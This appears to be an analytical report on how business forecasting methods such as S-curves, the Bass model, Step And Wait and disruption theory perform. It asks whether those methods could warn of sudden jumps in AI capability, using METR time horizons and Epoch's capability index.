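# What corporate disruption forecasting can teach about sudden jumps in AI capability

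## What is being forecast: a disrupted market or a jump in capability?

Companies use technology forecasting to predict which new technologies will matter to them, how soon, and what damage those technologies could do to their existing business. Common methods include growth curves, the theory of disruptive innovation, scenario planning, and charts that sort technologies by maturity or urgency. Companies pay for this work because successful firms have repeatedly lost their position to products their managers had seen and dismissed.

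People who study artificial intelligence similarly worry that an AI system might become much more capable in a single step, before laboratories, governments or the public have prepared for it. Business forecasters have spent decades trying not to be surprised, so it makes sense to look to their tools for help. But the surprises they prepare for may be different, and in everyday use "disruption" refers to at least four separate events.

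### Four events that people confuse

In 1997 Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, published *The Innovator's Dilemma*, a book about why well-managed companies lose their markets. His evidence came mainly from makers of computer disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s. He used "disruption" to mean an entrant taking over a market from established firms. The entrant starts with a product that existing customers consider worse, sells it to buyers who want something simpler or cheaper, improves it, and eventually takes the established firms' customers too. Intuit's QuickBooks, a bookkeeping program for small businesses, is one of the few cases that fit the theory closely, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* QuickBooks did not need a jump in the capability of accounting software to disrupt its market.

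Adoption is fast when many people start using a product within a short time. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and within ten years most American adults owned a smartphone. A product can spread that quickly while improving only modestly each year, and without ruining any company.

A capability jump is a change in performance. The rest of this report uses the definition in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical evidence on how AI might develop. It defines a jump as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from the past trend, and states its size in years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took five years, so the device is 95 years ahead of trend. By this measure,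 the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of trend. The cable failed within weeks, so the jump came with almost no adoption.

The remaining event is a growth-rate change, where progress speeds up and stays faster. AI Impacts found that after the printing press arrived, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. There is a recent example in AI. The top score on an index of model capability kept by the research group Epoch AI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described a similar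 pattern on another measure, with somewhat faster progress in 2025 but no very large jumps.

A forecaster who keeps using the old trend line after a jump is wrong by a fixed amount, but after a change in growth rate the error keeps growing. For example, if the frontier moves at 14 points a year, a forecaster still extrapolating at 6 falls another 8 points behind every year. On the day a surprising result comes out, a jump and a change in growth rate can look identical because there is only one point above the line. The two can also happen together. When the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft broke the airspeed record in 1956, it landed 19 years ahead of trend, and the record then began rising by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16.

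Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the measure and the trend used. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, yet AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Forecasters should therefore name the measure and the trend beforehand if they want to claim a successful warning.

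### What the business tools produce

S-curves come in two kinds. An adoption S-curve plots the share of eventual users who have taken up a product; a performance S-curve plots how good a technology is, on the claim that it improves slowly, then fast, then slowly again near some limit. Forecasters often fit the logistic function,

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ the midpoint and $k$ the steepness. The output is a curve with a number for every future date, which makes it easy to score. It is much harder to get right early on. Long before the midpoint the formula is almost the same as $Le^{-kt_0} \cdot e^{kt}$, a plain exponential, and a low ceiling close at hand fits the data about as well as a high one far away. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, makes this point about its own data in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: with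 only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data can give "wildly different asymptotes".

Analysts use disruption theory to predict whether a threat will make established firms flounder. They expect it to if the firms are steadily improving their products, the products have overshot what customers can use, and the firms could respond to a cheaper rival but probably won't. Such predictions can be checked if they were written down in time, as Christensen's were. He and Joseph Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch disk drives who ignored the 1.8-inch format would lose out to new competitors. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at one drive maker, publicly disagreed, and according to MIT Sloan Management Review he was right, since manufacturers no longer produce 1.8-inch drives. Christensen and Michael Raynor also predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would disrupt radiation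 imaging, but X-ray tomography and then MRI improved so quickly that ultrasound kept only specialised uses.

In scenario planning, a team writes several contrasting, internally consistent stories about the future and asks how the company's plans would fare in each. The stories usually have no probabilities attached, so no later event can count against them as forecasts. Researchers can instead test whether people who go through the exercise notice more, or prepare better, than people who don't.

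A technology radar is a chart that ranks technologies. The software consultancy Thoughtworks popularised a version with four rings (adopt, trial, assess and hold), and its staff move technologies between rings from one edition to the next. Each ring represents advice and has no date attached, so a researcher scoring an old radar first has to decide what should have happened to a technology in "assess", and by when.

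Gartner, a research and advisory firm, publishes the hype cycle, a chart on which new technologies rise to a peak of excitement, fall into disappointment and then level off in routine use. The vertical axis has no units, so a technology's place on the curve is hard to check. Gartner's analysts usually also estimate how many years remain until routine use, and readers can check the estimates in old charts against what happened.

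### How to score a warning

Suppose a team watches 1,000 technologies for a year and warns that some of them will jump. Twenty do, a base rate of 2%. The team had warned about 16 of those 20, a hit rate of 80%, and about 98 of the 980 that stayed on trend, a false alarm rate of 10%. Even with a high hit rate and a fairly low false alarm rate, only 16 of the team's 114 warnings were correct, about one in seven.

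A colleague who made the naive forecast that nothing unusual will happen would be right about 980 technologies, compared with the team's 898. But that forecast would be useless because it would miss every jump. The share of correct calls is therefore a poor score for forecasts of rare events, and neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate means much without the other.

The yearly chance of a jump may be far below 2%. The trends that AI Impacts studied averaged about one large, clear jump per thousand years of data, even though the group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Many of those years lie in distant centuries with thin records, so the figure is at best a rough guide for a modern industry. At that base rate, fewer than one in a hundred of the same team's warnings would be real. That many false alarms would matter much less if each prompted a week of extra testing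 than if each halted a factory.

Lead time is how far in advance a warning comes. A warning the day before a product launch counts as a hit, but it doesn't help a regulator who needs a year to act. Forecasters can usually get more lead time by reacting to weaker signs, but this also produces more false alarms.

Many predictions concern a quantity, and those need a date, a range and a simple rival forecast to beat. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a prediction that has all three. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that the best AI model would complete about half the time at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. A naive forecast would have repeated the best measured result at the time, about five hours. Extending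 the 2019–2025 trend, a tougher rival, gave a little under 20. By early March METR had measured a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. However, the measurement's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to distinguish a good forecast from a mediocre one.

Instead of waiting for outcomes, researchers can run a hindcast, in which they give a method only the data available up to some past date and score it on what followed. Keeping hindsight out is difficult, especially when choosing cases. Researchers who test a method only on technologies that became famous have already used hindsight to pick out the ones the method was supposed to identify.

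Books on business strategy mostly list such famous cases. Christensen and Raynor's two books discuss 77 examples of disruption. Researchers writing in MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed and interviewed one or more experts on each, without mentioning disruption until the end. They then compared the answers with the theory's four elements: established firms improve steadily, overshoot their customers' needs, have the ability to respond, and eventually flounder. Only seven cases, or 9%, showed all four. In 60 of the 77, the experts did not think that established firms had overshot their customers' needs. Readers may dispute individual judgements, but Christensen and Raynor picked these examples themselves.

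Even 77 perfect matches would leave the false alarm rate unknown. Estimating it would require counting the products that looked like disruptors but never became disruptors, such as the 1.8-inch drive, and few books cover those. An innovation's fame is also a poor guide to whether it produced a jump. AI Impacts estimates that AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the contest's previous two years. Penicillin did not produce a ten-year jump in the record of American deaths from syphilis either.

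### Two measures of AI capability

Applying any of this to AI requires a trend against which to measure a jump. Scores on a single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) make a poor trend because models soon reach close to 100%. Two measures used below avoid this problem.

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, by fitting one statistical model to the scores of many AI models on many benchmarks, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. The method resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

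$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. The units are arbitrary: Epoch fixes the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a difference in points has a meaning and a percentage increase does not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists the detection of rapid accelerations among its uses.

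Cotra's forecast is of METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI model's predicted success rate is 50%. To find it, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. Task length is the time people take, and the model usually takes much less. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

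Equal steps on this scale may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The task set has also had to grow. METR had called its readings above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

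On both measures, we can express a jump as years ahead of trend. The ECI frontier is rising 14 points a year, so a model 14 points above the trend line is one year ahead. If time horizons double every seven months, a model with four times the expected horizon is two doublings, or 14 months, ahead. AI Impacts ignored historical jumps of less than ten years, but months are probably a more sensible unit for AI, because with the same seven-month doubling a ten-year jump would mean a time horizon more than 100,000 times the expected one.

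Business forecasters designed most of their tools to track customers and competitors, and it isn't obvious that these tools can forecast jumps in AI capability. Adoption figures exist only once a product is on sale, but a laboratory can make a capability jump before anyone outside has used the model. Disruption analysts look for products that start out worse than the established ones, whereas a jump in capability produces a model that starts out better. The performance S-curve is the strongest candidate for forecasting jumps because it plots performance, which is what a jump would change. Researchers can use past data to test how well it has predicted the performance of ordinary technologies.

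## Do S-curves show when a technology will take off?

A forecaster can get a warning from an S-curve only by locating the steep part before the technology reaches it. Companies have tried this with adoption curves and performance curves. Adoption curves are more familiar because any firm with sales figures can draw one.

### Adoption curves

The standard adoption model comes from Frank Bass, a marketing professor who published it in 1969. Bass assumed that some people buy a new product on their own initiative while others copy existing owners. If $F$ is the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far, then

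$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

Here $1 - F$ is the share still to buy. Each year roughly a fraction $p$ of them buy unprompted and a further fraction $qF$ buy by imitation, so imitation matters more as the product spreads. With $p = 0$ the equation reduces to the logistic curve. Otherwise, sales peak at

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(q/p)}{p + q}$$

years after launch. For a typical product, with $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$, this gives about 6.2 years, by which time 46% of the eventual buyers own one. The date depends heavily on $p$, which is hard to estimate early on. If $p$ is really 0.003, the peak comes after 12.6 years.

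Bass's model measures time from a product's launch. A government could use it to estimate how soon most companies will be using a new AI model, which would help with planning, but the estimate would come too late to warn of the jump in capability.

### Performance curves and the missing ceiling

Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, made the performance S-curve popular with managers in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) summarises the reasoning. Engineers improve a new technology slowly at first because they haven't mastered it. Once they clear the early bottlenecks, the technology attracts researchers and money and improves quickly. Progress eventually slows because the technology reaches limits of scale or size, or because firms start investing in alternatives. A company that knew its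 technology's position on the curve would know when to switch to a new one.

That position is hard to find. For example, two technologies might both follow the logistic curve with a growth rate $k$ of 0.5 a year. One has a ceiling $L$ of 100 and reaches its midpoint $t_0$ in year 10. The other has a ceiling of 1,000 and reaches its midpoint in year 14.6.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
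|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 |
| 15 | 92 | 550 |

In year 4 the two readings differ by 5%, well within the error of most performance measures. By year 8 they differ by a third, but the first technology has already improved fortyfold and is two years from its midpoint. Anyone who waited for enough data to tell the two readings apart would have missed most of the rise.

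Bass's model has the same weakness. Launch sales equal $p$ times the size of the eventual market, so a market of 100,000 buyers with $p = 0.03$ and a market of a million with $p = 0.003$ both start at 3,000 sales a year. If $q = 0.38$ in both, total sales after two years are about 8,500 in the smaller market and 8,900 in the larger one. After ten years, they are about 81,000 and 261,000.

There is also a problem with the idea of take-off itself. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is

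$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

which is highest at the very beginning and falls from then on. The apparent take-off on a chart is ordinary exponential growth becoming large enough to see. On a logarithmic axis it disappears, and the curve is a straight line that gradually bends downwards. So a logistic forecast can't contain a jump, or even a rise in the percentage growth rate. It can only be a forecast of when progress will slow.

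### Real performance records look more like staircases

Marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis checked whether technologies follow Foster's curve. *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (Sood and Tellis, 2004) examined performance data for 23 technologies. In a journal article the following year, they covered 14 technologies in four markets and reported a series of steps and plateaus instead of a single S.

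Computer monitors show how S-curves can mislead a company. According to Sood and colleagues, the resolution of liquid-crystal displays first passed that of the older cathode-ray tubes in 1996. Cathode-ray tubes regained the lead for a few years, then lost it for good in 2001. Sony kept investing in the older technology throughout, while Samsung backed liquid crystal and became the world's largest maker of liquid-crystal monitors. A manager looking at a single S-curve for each technology would have expected the lead to change only once.

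Some of the staircase shape comes from how researchers collect the data. Sood and Tellis recorded the best product on sale each year, so the record changes only when someone launches a better one. But the plateaus can be very long. In their later study with James and Zhu, incandescent lamps went an average of nearly 20 years between improvements. A manager who mistook a long plateau for the top of the S could easily give up on a technology just before its next improvement.

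### How Step And Wait works

Sood and Tellis (who in 2011 also published a model of disruption) worked with two statisticians to turn the staircase into a forecasting method, which they called Step And Wait, or SAW. One part of the model estimates how big the next improvement will be and the other estimates how long it will take to arrive. In simplified notation, for technology $i$,

$$\text{expected step} = M\,a_i\,e^{rT + \beta Y} \qquad \text{expected wait} = K\,b_i\,e^{sJ + \gamma X}$$

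$M$ and $K$ are common to all technologies, while $a_i$ and $b_i$ are high for technologies that tend to take large steps or have long waits. The exponential terms adjust for circumstances. $T$ is the wait leading up to the step, $J$ is the size of the last step, and $X$ and $Y$ are covariates, other measured facts that might help predict steps and waits. The covariates here are the year the technology appeared, its order of entry into the market, the number of rivals, the number of earlier steps and the average earlier wait.

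For a brand-new technology, the forecast uses the typical step size and wait of the other technologies. As the technology builds up a record, the forecast moves towards that technology's own averages. The forecast is a flat line until the expected date of the next step, then a rise of the expected size, then another flat line. In the fitted model, newer technologies had bigger steps and shorter waits, and steps were smaller and waits longer when more technologies were competing.

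The researchers tested SAW with a hindcast on 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer memory, printers and car batteries. They held back the last five years for each technology, fitted SAW and its rivals to the earlier data, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The errors are in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.20 means missing by a factor of about 1.22. These are the median errors across the technologies:

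| Method | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Naive forecast | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz (a lopsided S-curve) | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The naive forecast, a horizontal line from the last known value, beat all three S-curves, with or without covariates, even though the curves were fitted carefully. In an appendix to *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues describe how they fitted the curves using data from all the technologies at once, as SAW does, and started each forecast from the last known data point.

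SAW came first, but without covariates its lead over the naive forecast was small. Adding covariates improved SAW's score on this measure but worsened it on a second, which divides the error by the level of (logged) performance. On that second measure, SAW scored 0.05 without covariates and 0.07 with them, against 0.06 for the naive forecast.

### Leaps or flat periods?

The results for individual technologies suggest that SAW achieved its low median error mostly by drawing flat lines for technologies that happened to stay flat, rather than by foreseeing leaps. These results come from the version of SAW with covariates.

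SAW was best or joint best on ten of the 25 technologies. On five of these (arc-discharge lamps, optical storage, copper and aluminium cable, galvanic batteries and flow batteries), its average error was 0.00. SAW's forecasts started from the last known value, so an error of zero over five years almost certainly means the technology didn't improve and the forecast was flat.

SAW did much worse on several technologies whose performance changed a lot. Its error was 1.39 for LED lamps and for laser printers, which is a factor of four, and 1.61 for magneto-optical storage, a factor of five. A plain exponential did better on all three, with errors of 1.32, 0.96 and 1.30. These are SAW's three worst cases, but choosing the exponential's four worst gives the same three plus copper and aluminium cable. SAW did better only on the cable, whose performance apparently did not change.

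The median doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on how large the worst misses are. The mean of the same 25 errors is 0.41 for SAW, 0.41 for the logistic and 0.42 for the exponential, so SAW's advantage disappears. The mean matters more to someone worried about jumps, since a method that is excellent on technologies that don't jump but wrong by a factor of four on LEDs gives no warning of the changes they are worried about.

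Wireless data transfer is the best candidate for a leap that SAW predicted. SAW's error there was 0.05, and the next best was 0.32. But wireless also had large, frequent steps in the fitted model, roughly sixfold every 2.7 years, and it is much easier to forecast another step for a technology that takes one every few years than to forecast the first step after 20 quiet years. Fibre optics had a similar pattern, yet SAW's error there was 1.21, probably because it predicted steps that didn't happen.

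Sood and colleagues suggest that their model could have alerted managers to the rise of lithium-ion car batteries before 2006, when General Motors was spending heavily on hydrogen fuel cells. They did not test this claim. Lithium-ion isn't a separate technology in their data, and galvanic cells, the category it would belong to, is one of the five with zero error.

### Steady trends with honest error bars

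Other researchers have run hindcasts in which simple exponential trends do well. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used historical data on 53 technologies, mostly unit production costs. They started from a generalised version of Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and shocks in neighbouring years are correlated.

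The advantage of this set-up is that the size of the likely error can be worked out beforehand. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ years of data and looks $\tau$ years ahead. If we ignore the correlation between shocks, then

$$\text{expected squared error} = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term is the pile-up of future shocks. The second comes from having estimated the drift imperfectly, and it takes over at long range. With five years of data and yearly shocks of about 10%, a typical error is a factor of 1.4 after five years and 2.7 after twenty. When Farmer and Lafond compared their predicted errors with the actual ones, the errors for many different technologies and horizons fell onto the same distribution. They could therefore put a believable range around a forecast, and they did so for the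 cost of solar panels.

Béla Nagy and colleagues compared how well several formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies. As quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), they concluded that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. They also found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecasting horizon, typically by 2.5% a year.

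Moore's law and Wright's law should give similar forecasts when production grows exponentially. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to $x^{-b}$, where $x$ is cumulative production. If production grows as $e^{gt}$, then cost falls as $e^{-bgt}$, which is Moore's law. In the hindcasts from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), when a Moore's-law forecast was too high, the Wright's-law forecast was usually too high by a similar amount. Wright's law looked slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts that long.

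### Why the hindcasts disagree

In Sood and colleagues' test without covariates, the exponential came last among the methods in the table, but Farmer and Lafond base a successful forecasting method on it. I think most of the conflict comes from differences in what each group measured and how they scored the forecasts.

 

Unit cost tends to fall smoothly because it reflects many small savings in materials, labour and scale. The best performance among products on sale depends on a single product, so it stays flat until a better one is released.

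Suppose a technology has the same chance of taking a step every year, with an average wait of $w$ years, and a forecaster estimates the trend from the last $m$ years. The trend line has a lower expected squared error than the naive forecast of no change only if $w$ is less than $m + 1$. With five years of data, the trend line is better for technologies that step more often than about every six years, and a flat line is safer for the others.

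The results also depend on how errors are scored. A technology that steps once every ten years on average has a 59% chance of staying flat through any five-year test. The naive forecast of no change is then exactly right more often than not, so its median error is zero even though it misses every step. Farmer and Lafond instead scaled errors by each technology's past volatility and checked whether they were as large as their model implied. Under that test, a forecast for a volatile technology can miss by a wide margin and still count as a success.

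The test periods also differ. Sood and colleagues used one five-year period for each technology, which may have been unusually quiet or busy, whereas the cost researchers made forecasts from many starting dates and over many horizons.

Neither approach reliably predicts when a jump will come. SAW gives a date for the next step, but its dates were inaccurate for several of the technologies that improved most. Farmer and Lafond's error bars allow for a large shock but don't indicate when it will happen. They are still useful afterwards, because a result far outside the range is good evidence that something has changed.

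### A live test on AI

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth in the horizon had started to slow eight months before they published. They offered the curve as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential trend, not as a rigorous forecast.

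A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, so the date of the turning point implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results from around that time, which were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. If the curve passed near those values, its ceiling was between three and four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model measured by then, was already above the implied ceiling, with the five-hour time horizon that Cotra had started from in January. Claude Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above the ceiling. METR had corrected that measurement down from 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached roughly ten times the ceiling. It could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's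 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites an article in The Information.

These measurements are rough, and METR enlarged its set of tasks over time. METR (2026) estimated that the horizons of the best models might need to be cut by about 30% because of noise in the human completion times, and could not rule out 60%. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Dividing a 40-hour week by 2.3 still leaves 17 hours, so the simple logistic curve was wrong by a wide margin.

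The fit went wrong for much the same reason as in the example with ceilings of 100 and 1,000. METR's researchers had also fitted a logistic curve, which put the turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted its exponential trend to its logarithm. On an ordinary scale, models with horizons of seconds or a few minutes hardly affect the fit, so the turning point depended on a few recent models whose horizons happened to rise in a nearly straight line. The logistic curve matched past horizons far more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but this did not help it predict the next model's horizon.

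Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon is its base capability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each part follows its own logistic curve. They estimated the turning point as November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. This version stays close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

It is harder to reject. Once both parts have passed their midpoints, neither can more than double, so the horizon can rise at most fourfold from its level in June 2026. Extending the seven-month doubling from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes gives a level of about six hours, so the plateau would be at most about 25 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is longer than that, but not by enough to reject it with confidence, given how far off the horizon estimates could be.

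The argument behind the two-part model is more persuasive than its dates. Ge and colleagues suggest that gains from larger models and more data were running out when reasoning arrived and kept the overall trend going. On this view, each component has its own S-curve, and the total keeps growing only as long as researchers find new components. That may well be right, but if so, the existing data can't show when the trend will end, because that depends on whether the next breakthrough arrives in time.

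So far the trend has sped up. Metavert puts METR's doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, compared with seven months for the original trend, and Faisal's November figure is 3.6 months. A later section covers Epoch AI's comparison of trend shapes on its own index. Part of the acceleration may come from the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model improving at a constant rate would pass quickly through that range, and its time horizon would seem to take off.

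An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Unlike a fitted curve, this forecast includes a cause that people can check separately. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast covers another year.

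Progress may look different on work that is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. It also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. That could be the start of a plateau on real work, but four months of data is far too little to locate a ceiling.

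## Do disruption theory and technology radars pick out the right threats in time?

An S-curve is only useful once a forecaster has chosen a technology to plot. A large company could plot hundreds, so its planners need a way to decide which ones deserve attention. Disruption theory gives them the rule of watching for inferior products that their best customers don't want. Hype cycles and technology radars give them a list that experts have drawn up. We can score both approaches on hits, false alarms and lead time.

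### How an inferior product takes over a market

In Christensen's explanation, a well-managed, established firm improves its product every year because its most demanding customers pay the best margins. Eventually the product improves faster than ordinary customers' needs grow. In Christensen and Raynor's example of word processing, typists in 1983 often had to stop and wait for the computer's chip to catch up, but twenty years later chips were faster than most customers could use. Customers who have more performance than they can use start to care more about price, size or convenience.

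The entrant's first buyers are people the established firm doesn't much want, because they spend little or have never bought anything similar. The firm could make a rival product, but its managers compare this small, low-margin market with the next upgrade for their best customers and choose the upgrade. Once the entrant's product is good enough for ordinary customers, they switch to it for its lower price or convenience.

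If this is right, a company can get an early warning, since the inferior product is on sale for years before it becomes dangerous. But plenty of inferior products stay inferior, so the theory helps with forecasting only if it separates the dangerous ones from the rest.

### Do Christensen's own cases fit?

The management researchers Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh carried out the expert survey of Christensen and Raynor's 77 examples, in which only seven cases showed all four elements of the theory. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, adds that 58% of the experts were academics. The rest had written book-length histories of the industries, analysed them for investors or worked in them. The economist Joshua Gans listed the count for each element in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*:

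| Element | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| They overshot what customers needed | 17 |
| They could have responded to the entrant | 47 |
| They floundered | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The mismatches reported in MIT Sloan Management Review are often basic. When Swift and Armour started shipping beef across the United States by refrigerated railcar, the local butchers they displaced were using tools and methods that had not changed for decades. The experts attributed the butchers' decline partly to the railways and economies of scale. Christensen and Raynor thought national postal services could have protected themselves by offering email, but one expert doubted it because postal managers had little control over prices or working practices.

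The journal later printed replies by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, of IE Business School, objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts were too few to judge 77 industries. He also counted more than 40 articles that had already tested the theory, but their results matter more than their number, and King and Baatartogtokh had cited several quantitative studies that did not support it. Ezra Zuckerman, of MIT, asked whether the theory's supporters and critics were both emphasising the wrong parts.

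Gans would discard the 24 cases without steady improvement, because he regards it as a condition for using the theory at all. He would also ignore overshooting, which he considers a side issue. He would then count how many of the remaining 53 cases ended in failure, using a stricter test than "floundered". Baatartogtokh answered in the comments that overshooting is central, because it explains why the entrant finds customers nobody else is serving.

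I think Gans is right that the figure of seven in 77 doesn't measure predictive accuracy. To measure that, we would need to know whether established firms floundered more often when the other elements were present, and the published totals don't show this. Firms floundered in 62% of all cases, but the rate among the 53 cases with steady improvement could be anywhere from 45% to 91%. If the four elements were independent, we would expect four or five of the 77 cases to show all of them by chance, which isn't far below seven.

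### Every technology in seven markets

In *Demystifying Disruption*, an early version of their 2011 article, Sood and Tellis (2010) avoided hand-picking cases by tracing every technology that firms had ever sold in seven markets, including lighting, computer memory and painkillers. This gave them 36 technologies and 1,942 technology-years of data. They defined a technology by its scientific principle, so LEDs and incandescent bulbs count separately, while bulbs with carbide and tungsten filaments count as one technology.

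For each technology, they recorded whether it entered the market performing better or worse than the leading technology on the main measure, such as light per watt, and whether it came from a new entrant or a firm already in the market. They then looked for two outcomes. In 20 cases, the new technology overtook the leading technology in performance. In eight cases, a firm selling the new technology gained a larger market share than the biggest firm selling the old one. I will call this toppling the leading firm.

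The results don't look much like Christensen's account. Firms already in the market introduced nine of the 17 technologies that started out worse, and only two of the 17 were cheaper than the leading technology at launch. His typical threat, a worse product from an entrant, describes eight of the 36 technologies. Two of those eight toppled a leading firm, as did six of the other 28. So a manager who raised the alarm about all eight would have had a hit rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 21%, which is barely better than picking technologies at random. (The paper gives percentages, and these are the counts they imply.)

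Sood and Tellis also built a model of the hazard $h(t)$, which is the chance that a technology topples the leading firm in a given year if it hasn't done so already. Leaving out the error term, it is

$$\ln h(t) = B(t) + \alpha_1 E + \alpha_2 L + \alpha_3 S + \alpha_4 C + \alpha_5 O + \alpha_6 P$$

$B(t)$ is a baseline that depends on the number of years since launch. The next four variables are each 0 or 1. $E$ is 1 if the technology came from an entrant, $L$ if it started out worse, $S$ if the firm introducing it was small, and $C$ if the technology was cheaper than the leading one. $O$ is the technology's order of entry into the market, and $P$ is its percentage improvement over the previous year.

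In the fitted model, low price and fast improvement raised the hazard, as Christensen would expect. Coming from an entrant and starting out worse both lowered it, the opposite of what he would expect. But the model uses six factors to explain only eight toppled firms, so none of these estimates is very secure. The price finding depends on just four technologies that were cheaper at launch. The raw counts suggest the opposite of the finding about starting out worse, since five of the 17 technologies that started out worse toppled a leading firm, compared with three of the 19 that started out better.

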